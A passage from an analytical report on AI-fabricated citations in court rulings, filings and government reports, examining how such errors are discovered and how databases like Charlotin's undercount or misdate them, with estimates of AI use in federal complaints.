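Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. About three weeks later, a lawyer for the company wrote to him that the opinion contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of real cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Within days,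 the state's lawyers asked for an explanation.

At first neither judge explained publicly what had happened. In October, after Senator Chuck Grassley had asked about AI, Neals admitted in writing that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Without the senator's questions, the AI use would probably have remained a suspicion.

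Outside the United States, a Québec court annulled an arbitration award in *ARIH Québec c. Santé Québec* over invented authorities. The Andhra Pradesh ruling in Charlotin's database may be another example, if the judge did use AI. Errors by arbitrators are probably harder to discover than errors by judges. Arbitration is usually private, and courts can normally set an award aside only on narrow grounds, so a losing party who finds an invented case may have little reason to publicise it.

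### Who notices, and how long it takes

No opposing lawyer checks a government report, so finding invented sources depends on whether someone happens to look up the references. The table gives the time from when outsiders could first read each document to when one of them noticed the problem, or to the latest date by which someone must have noticed.

| Document | Outsiders could read it from | Who noticed | Time taken |
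|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report | May 2025 | Journalists | One week |
| Deloitte report, Australia | July 2025 | A researcher | About three months at most |
| Deloitte report, Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2025 | Journalists | About six months |
| HHS funding notices | Late June 2026 | A lawyer suing HHS | Less than two months |
| English decision to prosecute | 7 October 2026 | The boy's lawyers | Eight days at most |
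| CorMedix ruling | 30 June 2025 | A lawyer for the company | About three weeks |

Lawyers with a case to win were generally quick to find invented sources. Journalists who read the MAHA report were just as quick, but it was a prominent and controversial document from a new administration. The Canadian health plan interested far fewer people, and its errors stood for six months. A more obscure document, such as a technical annex on road drainage, might never have a reader who checks its references.

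Any average of these delays would be too short, because it would leave out errors that nobody has found yet. The choice of starting date can also be misleading. In the English case, the boy's lawyers needed a few days at most to spot the invented case, but it had been in the file since April. They saw it only because the CPS disclosed the record during their challenge, and in most prosecutions nobody outside the CPS would read such a document.

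People who are hurt by a policy and can afford to sue have a reason to check its sources. When HHS cancelled grants, lawyers for the organisations that lost money went through the footnotes. No one had a comparable reason to go through either of the Deloitte reports. Invented sources are therefore probably caught more reliably in policies that provoke lawsuits than in routine documents that officials use without controversy.

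Academics sometimes discover invented papers because a language model has attributed those papers to them. Keyes and Tomblin Murphy could each say immediately that they had not written a paper cited under their name, which is stronger evidence than a failed search for it. The journalists could not have checked this way if the model had also invented the authors.

Internal watchdogs could fill part of the gap, but a Reuters investigation carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, found that shrinking staffs and fear of political retribution had largely sidelined the Justice Department's two watchdogs and limited new investigations into the administration. If one of them, the Office of Professional Responsibility, reports fewer AI cases next year, that may be because it has fewer investigators.

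### Why news stories cannot give a growth rate

Two general databases of AI incidents include some of this material. The AI Incident Database collects all kinds of harms and near misses involving AI, such as car crashes and deepfake fraud. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors group the reports about one event under a single number. Renfer's brief, for example, is *Incident 1434*. That entry depends on press coverage, so the editors sensibly write that the court "reportedly" said the brief contained fabricated quotations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor, which uses software to scan news articles and pick out those that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard.

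Neither project looks up the references in government documents, so an invented study that no journalist has reported will normally be missing from both. Charlotin's database also excludes the MAHA report and the two Deloitte reports because they did not lead to a court decision.

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026), an article for the news site Rest of World, describes five cases, one of them in South Africa, in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents. These are selected, striking examples, so a list of eight next year would not show that the problem had grown by 60%.

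A longer list would not show whether officials had become more careless, because its length also depends on how many cases outsiders catch and the press reports. Suppose that 100 government reports contain an invented study every year. If outsiders catch two of them one year and six the next, the yearly count triples although officials are no more careless. The count could also fall while the number of bad reports doubled, if editors tired of the subject and stopped running stories about it.

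One discovery can also lead to another. Deloitte had delivered its Australian and Canadian reports by July, and The Independent published its investigation of the Canadian one the month after the Australian refund made international news. The first story may have encouraged people to check the firm's other work, although Paoli does not report that it did. If it did, the two incidents are close together because of when people looked.

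News coverage also makes incidents difficult to count. Renfer's brief led to stories about his resignation in March, his reprimand in April and, it seems, the watchdog's referral in November, although the watchdog's own summary did not name him. Someone counting headlines could record three incidents, or even four, because the November headlines refer to two lawyers, one of whom invented nothing. The Canadian report could be dated to May 2025, when it was published, or to November, when its invented sources were discovered. With so few incidents, moving one or two is enough to change the trend.

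A growth rate would also have to account for how many documents governments publish and how many of those they draft with AI, and lists of news stories include neither number. The incidents show that invented sources have passed through health departments, prosecutors' offices and judges' chambers, and that officials often learned of them from outsiders.

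## How the court counts rose and then fell

Charlotin's court database is a better basis for estimating a growth rate than a list of news stories, because it is much larger and dates its entries by the court's decision. Its total grew twentyfold between May 2025 and November 2026. But it lists fewer decisions from each quarter of 2026 than from the quarter before. Courts may not have issued fewer such decisions, because Charlotin takes time to find them and may not have found all the recent ones yet.

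| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | 1.8 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 3.0 |
| Early April 2026 | Over 1,200 | About 5 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 (since 29 December) |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | 2.1 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.7 |

Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted the first of these totals. Demir gives the total for 19 October, and the last comes from Robert's profile of Charlotin in the ABA Journal.

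### Totals, decisions and entries

The running total includes every decision Charlotin has found, whatever its date. It can fall only if he deletes entries, so a rising total does not mean that the problem is growing. Demir wrote in October 2026 that "the cases keep growing" and cited the total of 2,203, but that total would have grown even if courts had issued only one such decision a month.

Counting decisions by date shows when courts dealt with the problem. Robert reports 462 decisions for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The first three quarters averaged 5.1, 4.8 and 4.1 decisions a day. Even with this decline, 2026 had more decisions by November than all earlier years combined.

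Robert describes these figures as a fall in court filings that contain hallucinations, but courts rule on a filing some time after receiving it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, almost four months passed between the filing and the sanctions. The decisions in one quarter therefore partly reflect filings from earlier quarters.

The last column of the table shows the number of entries added per day, which measures how fast Charlotin finds decisions and puts them on the list. An entry he adds today may concern a ruling from last week or last year. Between 29 December 2025 and 23 November 2026 he added 1,622 entries, but the four quarterly figures for 2026 sum to 1,390. The other 232 entries must be decisions from before 2026 that he found late.

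### Decisions that arrive late

Reporting delay, the time between a court's decision and its entry in the database, makes the counts for recent periods too low. The November total includes 1,390 decisions from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. Charlotin knew of only 712 of those earlier decisions at the end of December 2025, so the count for those years has since grown by about a third. The counts for the latest quarters of 2026 will grow too.

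Old copies of the database show the same thing on a smaller scale. By 25 May 2025, Willison could see 20 decisions from that month. In a later version, with 979 entries, Charlotin listed at least 23 from 12 to 25 May alone, and the number of decisions dated 25 May or earlier had risen from 116 to at least 179. The database had 212 entries on 16 July 2025, but a version with 1,312 entries listed 276 decisions dated that day or earlier.

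These later versions are undated, but Charlotin added entries at a fairly steady rate in early 2026, so each version's total indicates its rough date. The version with 912 entries is probably from early February, the one with 979 from mid-February, and those with 1,312 and 1,352 from the second half of April.

Some of the growth came from a wider search. Charlotin listed 39 decisions dated 5 to 14 November 2025 in the early February version and 42 in the late April version. He had added four decisions, three from Canada and one from New Zealand, and credited two of the Canadian ones to a contributor called Courtready. One American case, *Valve v. Rothschild*, was no longer listed under those dates, so he had either deleted it or changed its date.

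A contributor who sends in a batch of old Canadian rulings raises the count for 2025 only once. If much of the growth came from such batches, the counts for the quarters of 2026 may not grow by as much as the count for 2025 did. The search of earlier years may be nearly finished. Demir's figures imply 939 decisions from before 2026 as of 19 October, and Robert's imply only 944 about a month later.

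### Correcting the third quarter

A fair correction compares periods counted equally long after they ended, so simply adding a third to the 376 decisions of the third quarter would be wrong. The total of 712 dates from two days before the end of 2025, when Charlotin had had little time to find December's decisions. By the time Robert's article appeared, Charlotin had had almost eight weeks since the end of the third quarter to find that quarter's decisions.

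Insurers have the same problem with claims that arrive late, and they handle it with a table called a reporting triangle. Each row is the period in which events happened, and each column is how much later they were counted. Older periods have figures in more columns, and the growth from one column to the next in those rows is used to estimate how much the newer counts will grow. Three versions of Charlotin's list and Robert's figures are enough to fill in a small part of such a table.

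| Decisions dated | After 2 to 3 weeks | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–14 November 2025 | | | 39 | 42 |
| 14–22 January 2026 | 36 | 39 | | |
| April–June 2026 | | | | 435 |
| July–September 2026 | | | 376 | 405 (estimate) |

The ages are approximate and run from the middle of each period. The January row shows how quickly a recent count changes. In early February, Charlotin listed 36 decisions for those nine days. About two weeks later the total was 39, and two of the three additions were Australian.

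For the third quarter, the relevant row is November 2025, which was also about three months old when first counted. Its count then grew from 39 to 42, or by about 8%. Multiplying 376 by 42 ÷ 39 gives 405. On this estimate, the third quarter is still below the second, but the fall since the first quarter is 12% instead of 19%.

The factor depends on a net increase of only three decisions, so it could easily be wrong. A broader comparison gives a larger factor. In the early February version, the hundredth newest decision was from 9 January 2026, so at most 812 of the 912 entries could be from before 2026. The count of pre-2026 decisions later rose to 944, an increase of at least 16%. The same increase would lift the third quarter to about 437 decisions, level with the second quarter and 5% below the first. To match the first quarter, the third would have to grow by 23%, or by more if Charlotin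 also finds more decisions from the winter.

If these decisions arrive independently of one another, chance alone will typically make two quarters of this size differ by about 30. The drop of 27 between the first and second quarters is within that range. The recorded drop of 86 between the first and third quarters is well outside it, and the corrected drop of 57 is about twice the typical difference. A single year of data also cannot show whether courts issue fewer of these decisions every summer.

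The list has 117 decisions for the fourth quarter up to 23 November, or 2.2 a day. Reporting delay could account for all of this apparent sharp drop, so the count is not yet evidence that the rate fell. At the end of 2025, 232 decisions were missing from the list. If a similar number were missing in November 2026, and half of them belonged to the fourth quarter, the true rate would be 4.3 a day, slightly above the recorded rate for the third quarter.

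Better data would not be hard to collect. The table on Charlotin's site gives the date of each decision but not the date when he added it. If his downloadable spreadsheet has the same columns, a single download would show how many decisions came from each quarter, but not how long he took to add them. Someone who saved the spreadsheet every month for a year could track how many decisions from each quarter were added each month, and use those delays to correct each quarter's count properly. Charlotin could do this sooner if he has kept old versions of the spreadsheet.

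### Did the list itself grow more slowly?

The number of entries added per day is a second test of the fall, because reporting delay does not leave recent figures incomplete. Charlotin added about 5 entries a day between the end of December and 10 October 2026. From then until Robert's article on 23 November, he added 150, or about 3.4 a day, which suggests a slowdown of about a third.

The result depends heavily on when Robert took the total of 2,334 from the database. She doesn't give that date in her article, but she links to a Texas Lawyer article of 16 November about the falling numbers. If the total was from that day, the rate would be 4.1 a day. If it was from about 8 November, Charlotin would have kept adding entries as fast as before.

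The clearest slowdown came between 10 and 19 October, when the total rose by only 19 in nine days. A holiday or a busy teaching week could explain this. If the last total is from 16 November, he added 4.7 entries a day after 19 October, close to his earlier pace.

The number of new rulings could also have fallen before October even though Charlotin was adding entries at a steady rate. He added 639 entries between 4 June and 10 October, but by November he had recorded only about 530 decisions from those four months, assuming that decisions were spread evenly within each quarter. At least a hundred of the entries were therefore probably older decisions.

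The list could also grow more slowly if people's searches stopped finding new decisions. UNC Law Library reported in June 2026 that a librarian's Westlaw alert for these decisions had stopped working because Westlaw had reworded its warning about fake citations. Lexis was changing its notice at the same time. Anyone who searches for the old wording will miss new decisions until they notice the change. It is unclear whether Charlotin's contributors rely on such alerts. His list grew by 5 entries a day in the weeks before June and the four months after, so the rewording had no visible effect on his total.

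The entry rate therefore adds little to the case for a fall, because it is consistent both with a real decline that reached the list in October and with no decline. The counts by date are better evidence, and they make a modest fall between the first and third quarters more likely than not. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, but late entries could still shrink or erase it.

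### When the count peaked

The rise is much better established than the fall. In an analysis of incidents up to mid-December 2025, Social Science Space called that year's growth an "explosion". The versions from April 2026 support this, implying about 2.9 decisions a day between mid-July and 22 October 2025 and 4.0 a day over the next three weeks. The rate reached 5.1 a day in the first quarter of 2026.

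The peak may have come before the first quarter. In the version with 1,352 entries, Charlotin listed 559 decisions dated 22 October 2025 or earlier. He now lists 944 from before 2026, which leaves at most 385 for the last 70 days of 2025, or 5.5 a day. The number may be lower because some of the decisions he has found since April are probably older than 22 October. The rate for late 2025 could therefore be higher or lower than that of the first quarter.

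The peak could also have come later. Only 32 more decisions, about 7%, would bring the second quarter up to the first quarter's daily rate. The data therefore place the peak between mid-November 2025 and June 2026, most likely in the winter, but cannot identify the month. Late entries are still very unlikely to raise the counts enough to show growth like that of 2025. The daily rate rose by roughly 75% between the late summer of 2025 and the following winter. For the third quarter of 2026 to show another rise of that size over the first, Charlotin would have to find more than 400 additional decisions, which is more than he has recorded for that quarter so far.

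### The British tracker

Matthew Lee's list of British incidents does not show a fall. It had 76 entries on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 on 28 October. It grew by about three entries a week over those eight weeks, compared with an average of less than one a week between February 2025, when Lee knew of two or three incidents, and September 2026.

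These are the dates when Lee added the incidents to his list, however, and he adds them in batches. Thirteen of the 24 came in a single post. He relies partly on readers to send him judgments, and in September he wrote that he seemed to have more new readers every week. A growing readership could make the list grow faster even if British courts were issuing fewer of these judgments. Lee does add some rulings quickly. The September update included a disciplinary ruling from 25 August, in which a tribunal struck off a foreign lawyer who had used AI again after someone identified his first errors.

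Lee wrote in October that he had once expected better technology to solve most of the problem by now, and that he "was proved wrong". His numbers are too small to show whether cases fell worldwide. Even if all 24 entries were new judgments, they would be less than half a decision a day, against a worldwide rate of about four, so British cases could rise while the total fell. A proper comparison would sort Lee's 100 entries by date of judgment and correct the latest months for delay, as with Charlotin's entries.

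## Which fabrications get recorded and which do not

On his site, Charlotin writes that the full range of fake citations in court filings is "necessarily wider" than his database. An invented citation can drop out at several stages before it reaches the database. The California dog-custody case, *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, went through most of these stages before anyone caught the error.

### From the filing to the list

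In that dispute, both lawyers and the trial judge missed two fake cases, which ended up in the judge's order. ArcaMax, a syndicated news site, reports that the appeals court received no transcript of the trial hearing, so it is unclear what was said there. The error became public because Torres, who had asked for shared custody of the dog, lost and appealed. The appeals court agreed that the cases were fake but upheld the order because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026). Most people would not appeal a ruling about a dog, and if Torres had not, the order would still cite two nonexistent cases and no list would mention it.

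Fabrications most likely go unrecorded because nobody notices them. In the dog case, a hurried check could have suggested that the citations were sound, because one led to a real criminal case that had nothing to do with pets and the other used the name of a real case about spousal support. Wilkinson, the ethics committee member, told ABA Journal that lawyers may once have double-checked an opponent's citations only if they looked odd or supported something other than a routine point. A fake case cited for a rule that everyone accepts is therefore especially likely to go unnoticed. It also does the least harm, since a real case would probably have supported the same rule.

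An opponent who does notice may say nothing to the judge. Pointing out the error costs the client money, and it may not help if the other side's argument is weak anyway. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires a party who wants sanctions to send the request to the other side and wait 21 days before filing it. The party cannot file the request if the other side withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, so a lawyer can remove a fake case before a judge has any reason to write about it. The British prosecutors in the extradition appeal likewise dropped their invented cases from the main argument without telling the court why.

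A judge may notice a fabricated citation and ignore it, because a court that can decide the case on other grounds does not have to discuss every bad authority. Charlotin also does not count decisions that mention AI only in passing. Judges may have less reason to write about a mistake they do not intend to punish. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 cases in a year in which New York state judges responded to false material with sanctions or warnings. Six involved self-represented litigants, and the judges did not impose big fines on them. These cases left a record, but other judges may have only told someone in the courtroom to be more careful.

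Spoken warnings rarely reach the lists. Judges had questioned one lawyer about hallucinations at a hearing, but the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn left the lawyer out of her October 2025 analysis because the court had not yet issued a written opinion. Occasionally an incident is listed because the press reported it. Charlotin's entry "Unknown case", about an incident in Manchester in May 2023, is based on a report in the Law Society Gazette, a magazine for solicitors. He notes that it is unclear whether the court made any formal decision.

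Finally, the compiler has to find the decision. Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*, which quotes a New York Times article, describes a network of lawyers who set up LexisNexis alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and "nonexistent cases". One of them, Robert Freund of Los Angeles, publicly flagged more than four dozen examples in 2025. These alerts find judges' opinions, so they miss any filing that no judge has criticised. They could also miss an opinion in which the judge writes only that the court "was unable to locate" an authority.

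Losses at each point compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filing with fake citations has a 70% chance of making it through each of six points on the way to the list. Only about 12% of such filings would be recorded. If opponents became more watchful and the chance at their point rose to 84%, the list would grow by a fifth, even though people were filing no more fake citations than before.

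### Who appears in the lists

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* gives the most detailed breakdown of the American entries. On 9 October 2025 she downloaded Charlotin's US entries and selected 117 that involved lawyers or paralegals. She removed one duplicate and two cases that turned out to involve self-represented litigants, leaving 114 cases with orders dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. She then read the orders to identify the lawyers responsible and looked up the size of their firms, sometimes guessing that a lawyer worked alone.

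The 114 cases involved 129 law firms and government offices, because some briefs had lawyers from more than one firm. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%, and the rest fit neither category. Five lawyers appeared more than once, one four times in 30 days, and together the five account for at least 12 cases.

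The AI tool was named in only 34 of the 114 cases, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. Westlaw's AI tools came second with six. Pfefferkorn calls ChatGPT the most commonly used tool, which is probably right, but its share of all 114 cases could be anywhere from 16%, if it was used only in the 18 confirmed cases, to 86%, if it was also used in every case where no tool was named.

The same download contained 160 cases involving self-represented litigants, or 58% of the two groups combined. By June 2026 their share was about 60%, according to UNC Law Library. In Britain, Lee provisionally classes 64% of his 100 entries as involving litigants in person, the British term for people without a lawyer. He includes unrepresented companies and lawyers representing themselves in this group. Another 18% involve lawyers or their teams, and the remaining 18% are mixed or unclear.

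People without lawyers may be worse at checking AI output, but these shares cannot show whether they are. Lee warns that his figures do not establish comparative rates of error. A group's share of the list depends not only on its error rate, which is how often its AI-assisted filings contain fabrications, but also on how many such filings it makes and how often the fabrications get recorded.

Differences in recording could produce the American split by themselves. Suppose lawyers and self-represented litigants each submit 100 filings that cite an invented case. If 60 of the self-represented litigants' filings and 40 of the lawyers' lead to a recorded decision, self-represented litigants will account for 60% of the list.

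One might expect such a gap because a self-represented litigant often faces a professional lawyer, who has access to a legal database and is paid to find weaknesses. A lawyer who gets caught is also more likely to know how to withdraw the filing quietly. But a judge may be more willing to write at length about a lawyer, who should have known better, than about a layperson. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* says it is impossible to know how often self-represented plaintiffs cite fictitious cases.

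The figures for firm size have the same weakness. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by solo and small practices, so they would fill much of the list even if lawyers at every firm were equally careful. Showing that small firms do worse would require knowing their share of court filings. Her explanation, that overworked lawyers with little support are more likely to rely on AI without checking it, is plausible. But large firms also have more staff to find an error after filing and more to lose if it becomes public, so they may correct more of their mistakes before a judge sees them.

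An empty category is even weaker evidence. In October 2025 Charlotin's US list had no entries under "Prosecutor", which could mean prosecutors were careful or nobody had caught one yet.

### Courts that publish their decisions

In June 2026 federal courts accounted for about two thirds of Charlotin's US entries, although, as Hicks notes, state courts receive the vast majority of American cases. Federal filings are in a single electronic system, PACER, while state records are scattered. CourtListener is only now preparing to add filings from the courts of five states. *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025), a Volokh Conspiracy post on an early version of the database with 87 cases, pointed out that many state trial court decisions never reach a searchable database and that the same is probably true abroad.

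Some of the difference between federal and state courts is probably real. Many state cases are traffic offences, evictions and small debts, in which people rarely cite precedent, while federal lawsuits tend to involve long written arguments. But that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. New York has one of the busiest state court systems in the country, and 13 cases in a year is very few for it.

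Lee's list has a similar gap. Employment tribunals account for 24% of his entries, the First-tier Tribunal for 21% and the Upper Tribunal for 16%. The County Court, which handles most civil claims in England and Wales, accounts for 5%. Employment tribunals publish their judgments online, while most County Court judgments are never published. Many people also appear in tribunals without a lawyer, so the high proportion of tribunal cases could raise the list's share of litigants in person.

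Differences between countries are harder to interpret. All but five of the more than 22 decisions that Charlotin had listed from the 30 days before the 2025 blog post were American. The United States has many lawsuits and AI users, but it also has commercial publishers that make opinions searchable within days, and a network of volunteers who search in English. A country that publishes only its highest courts' rulings could have as many fabrications per lawsuit and hardly appear on the list. Liu and colleagues say that even in the United States, many opinions are available only on Westlaw or Lexis, and some are on neither.

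The trend in Charlotin's count is reliable only if the share of relevant decisions he finds stays constant. If he always found half of them, his count would still double when the true number doubled.

### When the chance of being recorded changes

Press attention probably helped the list grow in 2025. Charlotin told Robert that he gave four or five interviews a week in the database's first six months, and that things have been calmer since. Each article made more lawyers and judges aware of the list, and he asks readers to send him cases. Pfefferkorn found the database through an article by the news site 404 Media. If fewer people hear about the list, fewer may send him decisions, which could make the number of cases in 2026 look lower than it was.

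However, publicity affects counts by date of entry more than counts by date of decision, because a new volunteer can search for rulings from 2024 as easily as for last week's. Counts by decision date are therefore safer, though someone who relies on alerts will mostly send him new rulings.

Compilers' time also limits how many decisions they can record, however many there are. Lee wrote in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, that it takes time to write up each decision he is sent. Charlotin's software eases this limit for him, but his steady pace of about five entries a day in early 2026 could still partly reflect how much one person can process.

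Lawyers and judges have become more likely to look for fake cases. In *Noland*, the opponents lost their claim to legal fees, having apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court demanded an explanation. The ABA Journal reports that the federal appeals court in Chicago and a federal trial court in Mississippi have also criticised lawyers for missing an opponent's fake citations. After rulings like these, a careful lawyer will look up the other side's cases. The lists may also make lawyers and judges more vigilant. In one decision that Freund sent to Charlotin, the court cited the database to show how common hallucinations had become.

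Automatic citation checkers have the same effect when opponents and clerks use them. Since 2024 developers have been able to run a whole brief through CourtListener's free service, which compares each citation with more than 18 million in its collection. Checking the other side's brief therefore takes much less work. Such tools are best at finding cases that do not exist, so a list that depends on them will undercount misrepresented holdings. Lawyers can also use the tools before filing, in which case a lower count would reflect fewer errors.

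If detection improved during 2026, the fall in recorded decisions would understate the fall in bad filings. But it could overstate that fall if judges began writing less about fake citations. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that judges complain the problem distracts them from the merits of their cases, which is a reason to deal with it briefly. A judge shocked by a first fake case in 2024 may have written ten pages about it, and by the twentieth may strike the citation in one line without mentioning AI. That one-line decision would probably not qualify for Charlotin's list, and few search alerts would find it.

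The 2025 rise is probably too large for better detection to explain all of it. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, found 37 American decisions from 2024 in Charlotin's database and 524 from 2025. If detection alone explained this fourteenfold increase, courts would have recorded at most 7% of bad filings in 2024, even if they recorded all of them in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), a separate analysis of court opinions, found a sevenfold increase by October. The 2026 fall is much smaller, and a modest change in how judges write or how volunteers search could produce it.

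In the spring of 2026, a UNC librarian's Westlaw alert stopped working. The librarian writes that they would not otherwise have noticed that Westlaw had reworded its warning.

The new Lexis notice, which replaces wording in use since June 2023, refers to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" and does not mention AI. Users could not yet search for its text in early June, so the librarian's count of 889 decisions on Lexis covers only those with the old warning. Anyone who repeated that search a few months later would find almost the same number and might conclude that lawyers had stopped citing fake cases.

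The librarian noticed because the alert stopped completely. If it had missed only one decision in five, the failure would have been much harder to spot and would have looked like a gradual improvement. Westlaw has since added a category to its subject index for lawyers' use of AI, which should be more stable than the wording of a notice. By June, its editors had placed only 54 headnotes (short summaries of points of law) in that category, compared with 797 decisions that had the warning.

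### Estimating what is missing from two lists

If two people compile lists separately, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many decisions both have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The formula is:

estimated total = (decisions in list A × decisions in list B) ÷ decisions in both lists

Suppose list A has 400 decisions, list B has 300, and 200 are in both. Two thirds of B's decisions are also in A. If B is a fair sample of all the decisions, then A contains about two thirds of them, so the total is about 600. The two lists together contain 500 different decisions, so about 100 are missing from both.

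The estimate is too low if one compiler copies from the other, for example if B's compiler adds 60 decisions from list A without finding them independently.

| | List A | List B | In both | Estimated total | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate searches | 400 | 300 | 200 | 600 | 100 |
| B copies 60 entries from A | 400 | 360 | 260 | 554 | 54 |

The estimated number of missing decisions has fallen by almost half, although nobody has discovered any new ones. The copied entries make list A look more complete than it is. If B's compiler copied the whole of list A, the formula would give a total of 500, implying that nothing was missing. Charlotin's database therefore cannot be paired with the compilation by Liu and colleagues, which includes his data.

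Compilers who never copy from each other can still cause the same problem by searching in the same way. Freund and others find decisions through LexisNexis alerts and send some of them to Charlotin, so his list and Lexis's flagged decisions will overlap more than two separate searches would. A decision that is easy for one compiler to find is also usually easy for the other. The estimate would instead be too high if one compiler concentrated on federal courts and the other on state courts, because few decisions would appear in both lists. Failing to match two spellings of the same case name would also make it too high.

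A better pair may be Charlotin's federal entries for 2025 and the 367 federal cases that UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports for that year. If about two thirds of Charlotin's 524 American decisions for 2025 were federal, as in his US list as a whole, he had roughly 355. The similar totals do not show that the two lists contain the same cases. If they share 300 cases, the estimated total is about 434, with about 12 missing from both lists, but if they share 200, it is about 651, with almost 130 missing.

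Nobody appears to have published the overlap between UIC's list and Charlotin's database. Someone with both could probably work it out in a few days by matching docket numbers, but would need to ask whether UIC used Charlotin's database to find cases. Westlaw and Lexis would also be useful to compare, because their editors presumably flag decisions separately, but UNC's librarian gives only the totals.

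Even if the two lists were matched perfectly, comparing them would estimate only the number of decisions that a compiler could have found. An order that no database contains cannot appear in either list, and neither can a fake case that nobody noticed. Before Torres appealed, the order about his dog was on no list, so comparing two lists would not have revealed it.

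## How many filings use AI, and how rare the recorded failures are

Turning Charlotin's count of 2,334 cases into a failure rate requires knowing how many court filings used AI. The count would be alarming if there were 5,000 such filings, but trivial if there were 50 million. Courts publish how many lawsuits they receive, but not how many documents people drafted with AI, so researchers have had to estimate that number from the documents themselves.

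### Lawsuits, filings and AI-assisted filings

The number of lawsuits is the easiest denominator to find. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* lists 303,563 civil cases in federal trial courts for the year to September 2025, or 249,782 excluding prisoners' petitions. State courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million the year before, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*.

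These totals can change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, reports that federal civil filings fell 26% in 2024, partly because of fewer filings in one mass litigation over earplugs. If the number of recorded failures had stayed level that year, the rate per lawsuit would have risen by about a third, even if nobody had become more careless.

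A lawsuit can include a complaint and dozens of motions and briefs, any of which could cite a fake case. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that cases with a self-represented party averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first six months by mid-2025, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5. The number of fake citations per lawsuit could therefore rise even if the rate per document stayed the same. But a docket entry can be just a judge's order or a hearing notice, and nobody appears to publish a total of the documents that cite law.

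The most relevant denominator for human oversight is the number of *AI-assisted filings*, meaning court documents drafted wholly or partly with generative AI, whether or not they contain errors. Other filings don't count because a lawyer who writes a brief without AI has no AI output to check.

### AI text in federal complaints

Shah and Levy studied records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases. The self-represented share stayed near 11% until 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers hardly changed. AI may have helped more people sue without a lawyer, but the self-represented share does not measure AI use. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law could also have led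 people to go to court without a lawyer.

Shah and Levy therefore tested the complaints directly. They ran a random 200 from each year, 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The last figure is based on only 36 flagged complaints, so sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 13% to 24%.

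Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before chatbots were in wide use. This largely resolves two objections from Georgetown Law: that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not include legal text, and that detectors often mistake human writing for AI. The result does not show how much AI text Pangram misses. Georgetown Law cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) likewise measured the rate of false alarms using college application essays from before ChatGPT, but could not count misses because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI.

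The sample also contains too few self-represented litigants. It comes from CourtListener's archive, which depends on documents that users upload, and those users are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more, as Shah and Levy suspect, the true share is higher than 18%. (Georgetown Law describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented filings, but the sample included both kinds.)

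*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a University of Miami study, looked for AI text only in self-represented complaints. It tracked self-representation across about 2.8 million federal filings from 2008 to 2025 and found a similar rise. Its estimate of AI use comes from 12,842 complaints in two categories, civil rights cases and cases under various other federal statutes.

Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on how even its sentence lengths were, how often it used words that chatbots favour, and how varied its vocabulary was, then flagged those whose average rank across these features was in roughly the top quarter. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored that high, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share flagged among them from the share flagged among later complaints. The remainder was 13.9% of freely written complaints, 4.3% of those on standard court forms, and 9.8% of both together.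 With different cut-offs, the 13.9% figure ranged from 10.3% to 15.4%.

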